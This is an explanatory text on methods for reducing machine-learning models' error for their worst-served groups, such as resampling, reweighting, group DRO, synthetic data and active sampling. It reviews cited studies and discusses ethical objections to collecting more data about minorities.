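*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that under-sampling can achieve low error on a minority in very large networks where giving the minority's records extra weight fails. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers one explanation, based on classifiers that place the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest records of each class. Only the most extreme records determine such a boundary, and those in a group of 900 will usually be more extreme than those in a group of 100. Discarding 800 records from the larger group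 removes this difference, but copying the smaller group's records does not. The argument applies when extreme values are fairly common.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that basic under-sampling or reweighting matched the best specialised methods and trained faster. They also found that knowing people's groups mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. Developers who can label only some records by group should therefore start with the ones they use to compare models.

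Correcting the distribution of one feature can distort another's. Suppose a survey has the right mix of city and country residents but too many graduates, most of whom live in cities. Discarding graduates would leave too few city residents. In *Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling*, Hauptmann and Kramer (2026) modified a method that removes records until software can no longer distinguish the sample from a representative one. Their version gives less weight to the most distorted features, so it discards fewer records. Predictions made with it were not significantly worse, but it leaves more distortion in those features.

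### Training for the worst-served group

Weighting and resampling still minimise an average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead looks for the model whose worst-group error is as low as possible:

minimise over *θ* the largest *R_g*(*θ*)

The software gives each group a weight and adjusts the weights during training. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by *e*^(*η* × error), where *η* controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 0.2 and 0.6, and *η* is 1, their weights become 0.40 and 0.60. The software then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the weighted error and repeats the process.

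In the earlier lending example, worst-group training would set the cutoff at 0.6. Both groups would then have the same error rate, but there would be five times as many mistakes in total, and whether that is fairer is an ethical question.

Large neural networks cause the same problem for group DRO as for weighting. If a network fits every training record, every group's training error is close to zero, so group DRO has no worst group to improve. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) reports that group DRO failed in such networks until a strong regularization penalty or early stopping was added. With these changes, accuracy for the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

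Group DRO also needs a group label for every training record, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. Very small groups can make it unstable. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) had only five training examples of women with one type of lung cancer. On small datasets, the weights can collapse onto a single hard group, so the researchers added a penalty that pushed them back towards equal values.

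Results on hospital records were much less encouraging. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested five prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would die in hospital. The largest dataset covered 212,140 patients. They compared ordinary training of one pooled model with group DRO, balanced sampling, separate models for each group and choosing the model with the best worst-group result. With few exceptions, the alternatives did no better than ordinary training. In one exception, balanced sampling roughly halved the average difference between predicted and actual risk of death for Black patients, who made up about 4 per cent of that dataset.

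The results may differ partly because the studies tested on different kinds of data. Idrissi and colleagues noted that the datasets commonly used to study worst-group accuracy are substantially imbalanced. Pfohl and colleagues used mostly large datasets and acknowledge that they could have missed benefits for small samples or extremely rare groups. They recommend collecting more records from a group, or measuring features that predict the outcome better, to improve that group's results beyond what ordinary training achieves.

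### Weights compared with a better dataset

If developers collected 1,000 new records, with 300 from the smaller group, every record would have a weight of 1 and the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. To get the same precision by weighting data in which that group has its original 10 per cent share, they would need about 1,440 records.

Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the weights already have an ideal form, a different mix of records with suitable weights can estimate the same average error more precisely. The ideal weight is lower for groups whose errors vary more, so those groups should supply more records.

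They also tested importance weighting on the five datasets described earlier, and group DRO on the two image datasets. Both methods helped most when one group was almost absent, and helped less as the mix improved. Neither helped as much as starting with a well-composed dataset. Group DRO reduced the groups' errors more than importance weighting did. Importance weighting made little difference on the course and census data, and it worsened predictions of book ratings.

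### Synthetic records

When real records are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, did this for software that marks school science answers. English-language learners wrote about 14 per cent of the answers to a Californian science test, and few of their answers earned the top score of 2. A scoring model can therefore learn to associate top scores with the way fluent speakers write.

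BRIDGE is the researchers' method for filling this gap. A language model rewrites the scientific content of a fluent speaker's top-scoring answer in the style of a learner's answer. A second model then rejects results that look artificial. The researchers tested the method on five questions with about 200,000 answers each. But they trained the scoring model on only 1 per cent of the training data, which left roughly 5 to 26 top-scoring learners per question. They then added 20 answers of one kind to the training data and averaged the results over ten runs.

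The table compares the gap between fluent speakers and learners in the share of top scores. Each figure is the model's gap minus the human markers' gap, in percentage points, so zero would mean that the two gaps were equal.

| Question | Nothing added | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
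| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

BRIDGE did better than copying or paraphrasing on every question, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But it did not help on question 4, and results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points around an average of 0.50 on question 5. The researchers report significant improvements for questions 1 and 5. Real answers barely helped on question 5, so the results don't show that synthetic answers are generally better than real ones.

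The measure compares how many students in each group get the top score, but it doesn't measure whether the right students get it. A model could close the gap by missing some excellent learners and giving undeserved top scores to other students. The paper's formula shows that these errors can offset each other, but its results do not report them separately.

Unlike copies, synthetic answers of this kind combine knowledge about good science answers with knowledge about learners' writing, which gives the scoring model examples of the two together. But they contain no new observations of how top-scoring learners write. If those students explain a concept in a way that appears in neither source, BRIDGE cannot supply it.

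Wang and colleagues therefore have to assume that content and style are separable. They show that software can often tell learners' answers from fluent speakers' answers that earned the same score, and they attribute the difference to style. But answers with the same score can also differ in content. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail when a test also assesses language. Developers can check synthetic records only against real ones, as this study did, so they still need real test cases from the group.

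### Collecting more from the worst-served group

Developers who can collect new records could spend the whole budget on a mix chosen in advance, or they could let the model's errors guide them. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose a simple procedure:

1. Train an initial model.
2. Measure its error for each group on a fixed comparison set.
3. Collect a new record from the group with the highest error and use it to update the model.
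4. Repeat the second and third steps.

For models such as logistic regression, they prove that the expected worst-group error is at most the lowest achievable value plus two other terms. One term shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates. The other depends on how accurately the comparison set measures each group's error, and the group with the fewest records in that set limits this accuracy. A small group therefore needs enough records for comparison as well as for training.

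The researchers simulated data collection by testing the procedure on existing datasets. On 101,766 hospital records, it reduced errors in predicting readmission for the two oldest age groups. In two smaller datasets, error fell for the worst-served group but typically rose for the others. The procedure accepts such losses only where they help the worst-served group, unlike methods that make some predictions worse just to equalise error rates.

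If new records always come from the worst-served group, a group whose outcomes are hard to predict may remain the worst-served and use up the whole sampling budget. Abernethy and colleagues therefore draw from the whole population with a chosen probability, and otherwise from the worst-served group. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) also studies how to allocate a fixed budget, using a method that accounts for uncertainty about each group's error. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that no collection scheme can repair wrong labels.

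According to Rolf and colleagues, companies collected extra data for the groups their face software served badly, and this reduced the errors that *Gender Shades* had exposed.

### Objections to targeted collection

Targeted data collection may be wrong even if it makes software more accurate. Rolf and colleagues, citing Paullada and colleagues, warn that it can sidestep people's consent or burden them with undue surveillance.

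The better way to fill a gap in the data is to ask people for consent and let them refuse, but a company in a hurry may be tempted to copy pictures from the web or make data sharing a condition of a service. FHIBE, the face benchmark described earlier, shows that collecting data with consent is possible but expensive. Consent can also introduce selection bias, because people who distrust the collector are more likely to refuse.

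A list of who belongs to a minority can also harm the people on it if it leaks or someone uses it for another purpose. Safeguards such as those in the EU's AI Act reduce this risk, but they depend on the collector obeying the rules, which may not reassure people with good reason to distrust institutions.

Collecting new data places the heaviest burden on members of small communities. Suppose a minority of 10,000 people lives among 990,000 others, and a developer wants 2,000 people from each group. The developer would need a fifth of the minority but only 0.2 per cent of everyone else, so each member of the minority would be about 100 times as likely to be needed. If ten developers did this separately, many people in the minority would face several requests.

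Developers could first run a small trial to check that more records would help. They could also share one dataset and pay participants. Rolf and colleagues suggest that if a group's share of the best data mix is far larger than its share of the population, developers should ask why, since a better model or better features might be preferable to more data.

A serious objection to adding data about a group is that it may not benefit people who object to the system itself. Women may get better treatment if more of their heart attacks are recorded, but adding photographs of a minority can help police track its members. Defenders reply that where police already use face recognition, leaving a minority out of the training data does not protect it from the software and may only expose its innocent members to more false matches.

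That reply is strong for false matches but weaker for misses, because fewer misses mainly help whoever is searching. It also assumes that greater accuracy will not increase use. If better data halved the false match rate but police ran three times as many searches, they would get 50 per cent more false matches. An accuracy test cannot be used to predict how many searches police will run, so the decision whether to use a system, and for what, should come before collecting data to improve it.

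People can also help to test a system without helping to train it. *Gender Shades* exposed large errors using only portraits of public officials. Critics can use such evidence to argue against a system or for improving it. But once a test set is public, its creators may be unable to stop developers from training on it.
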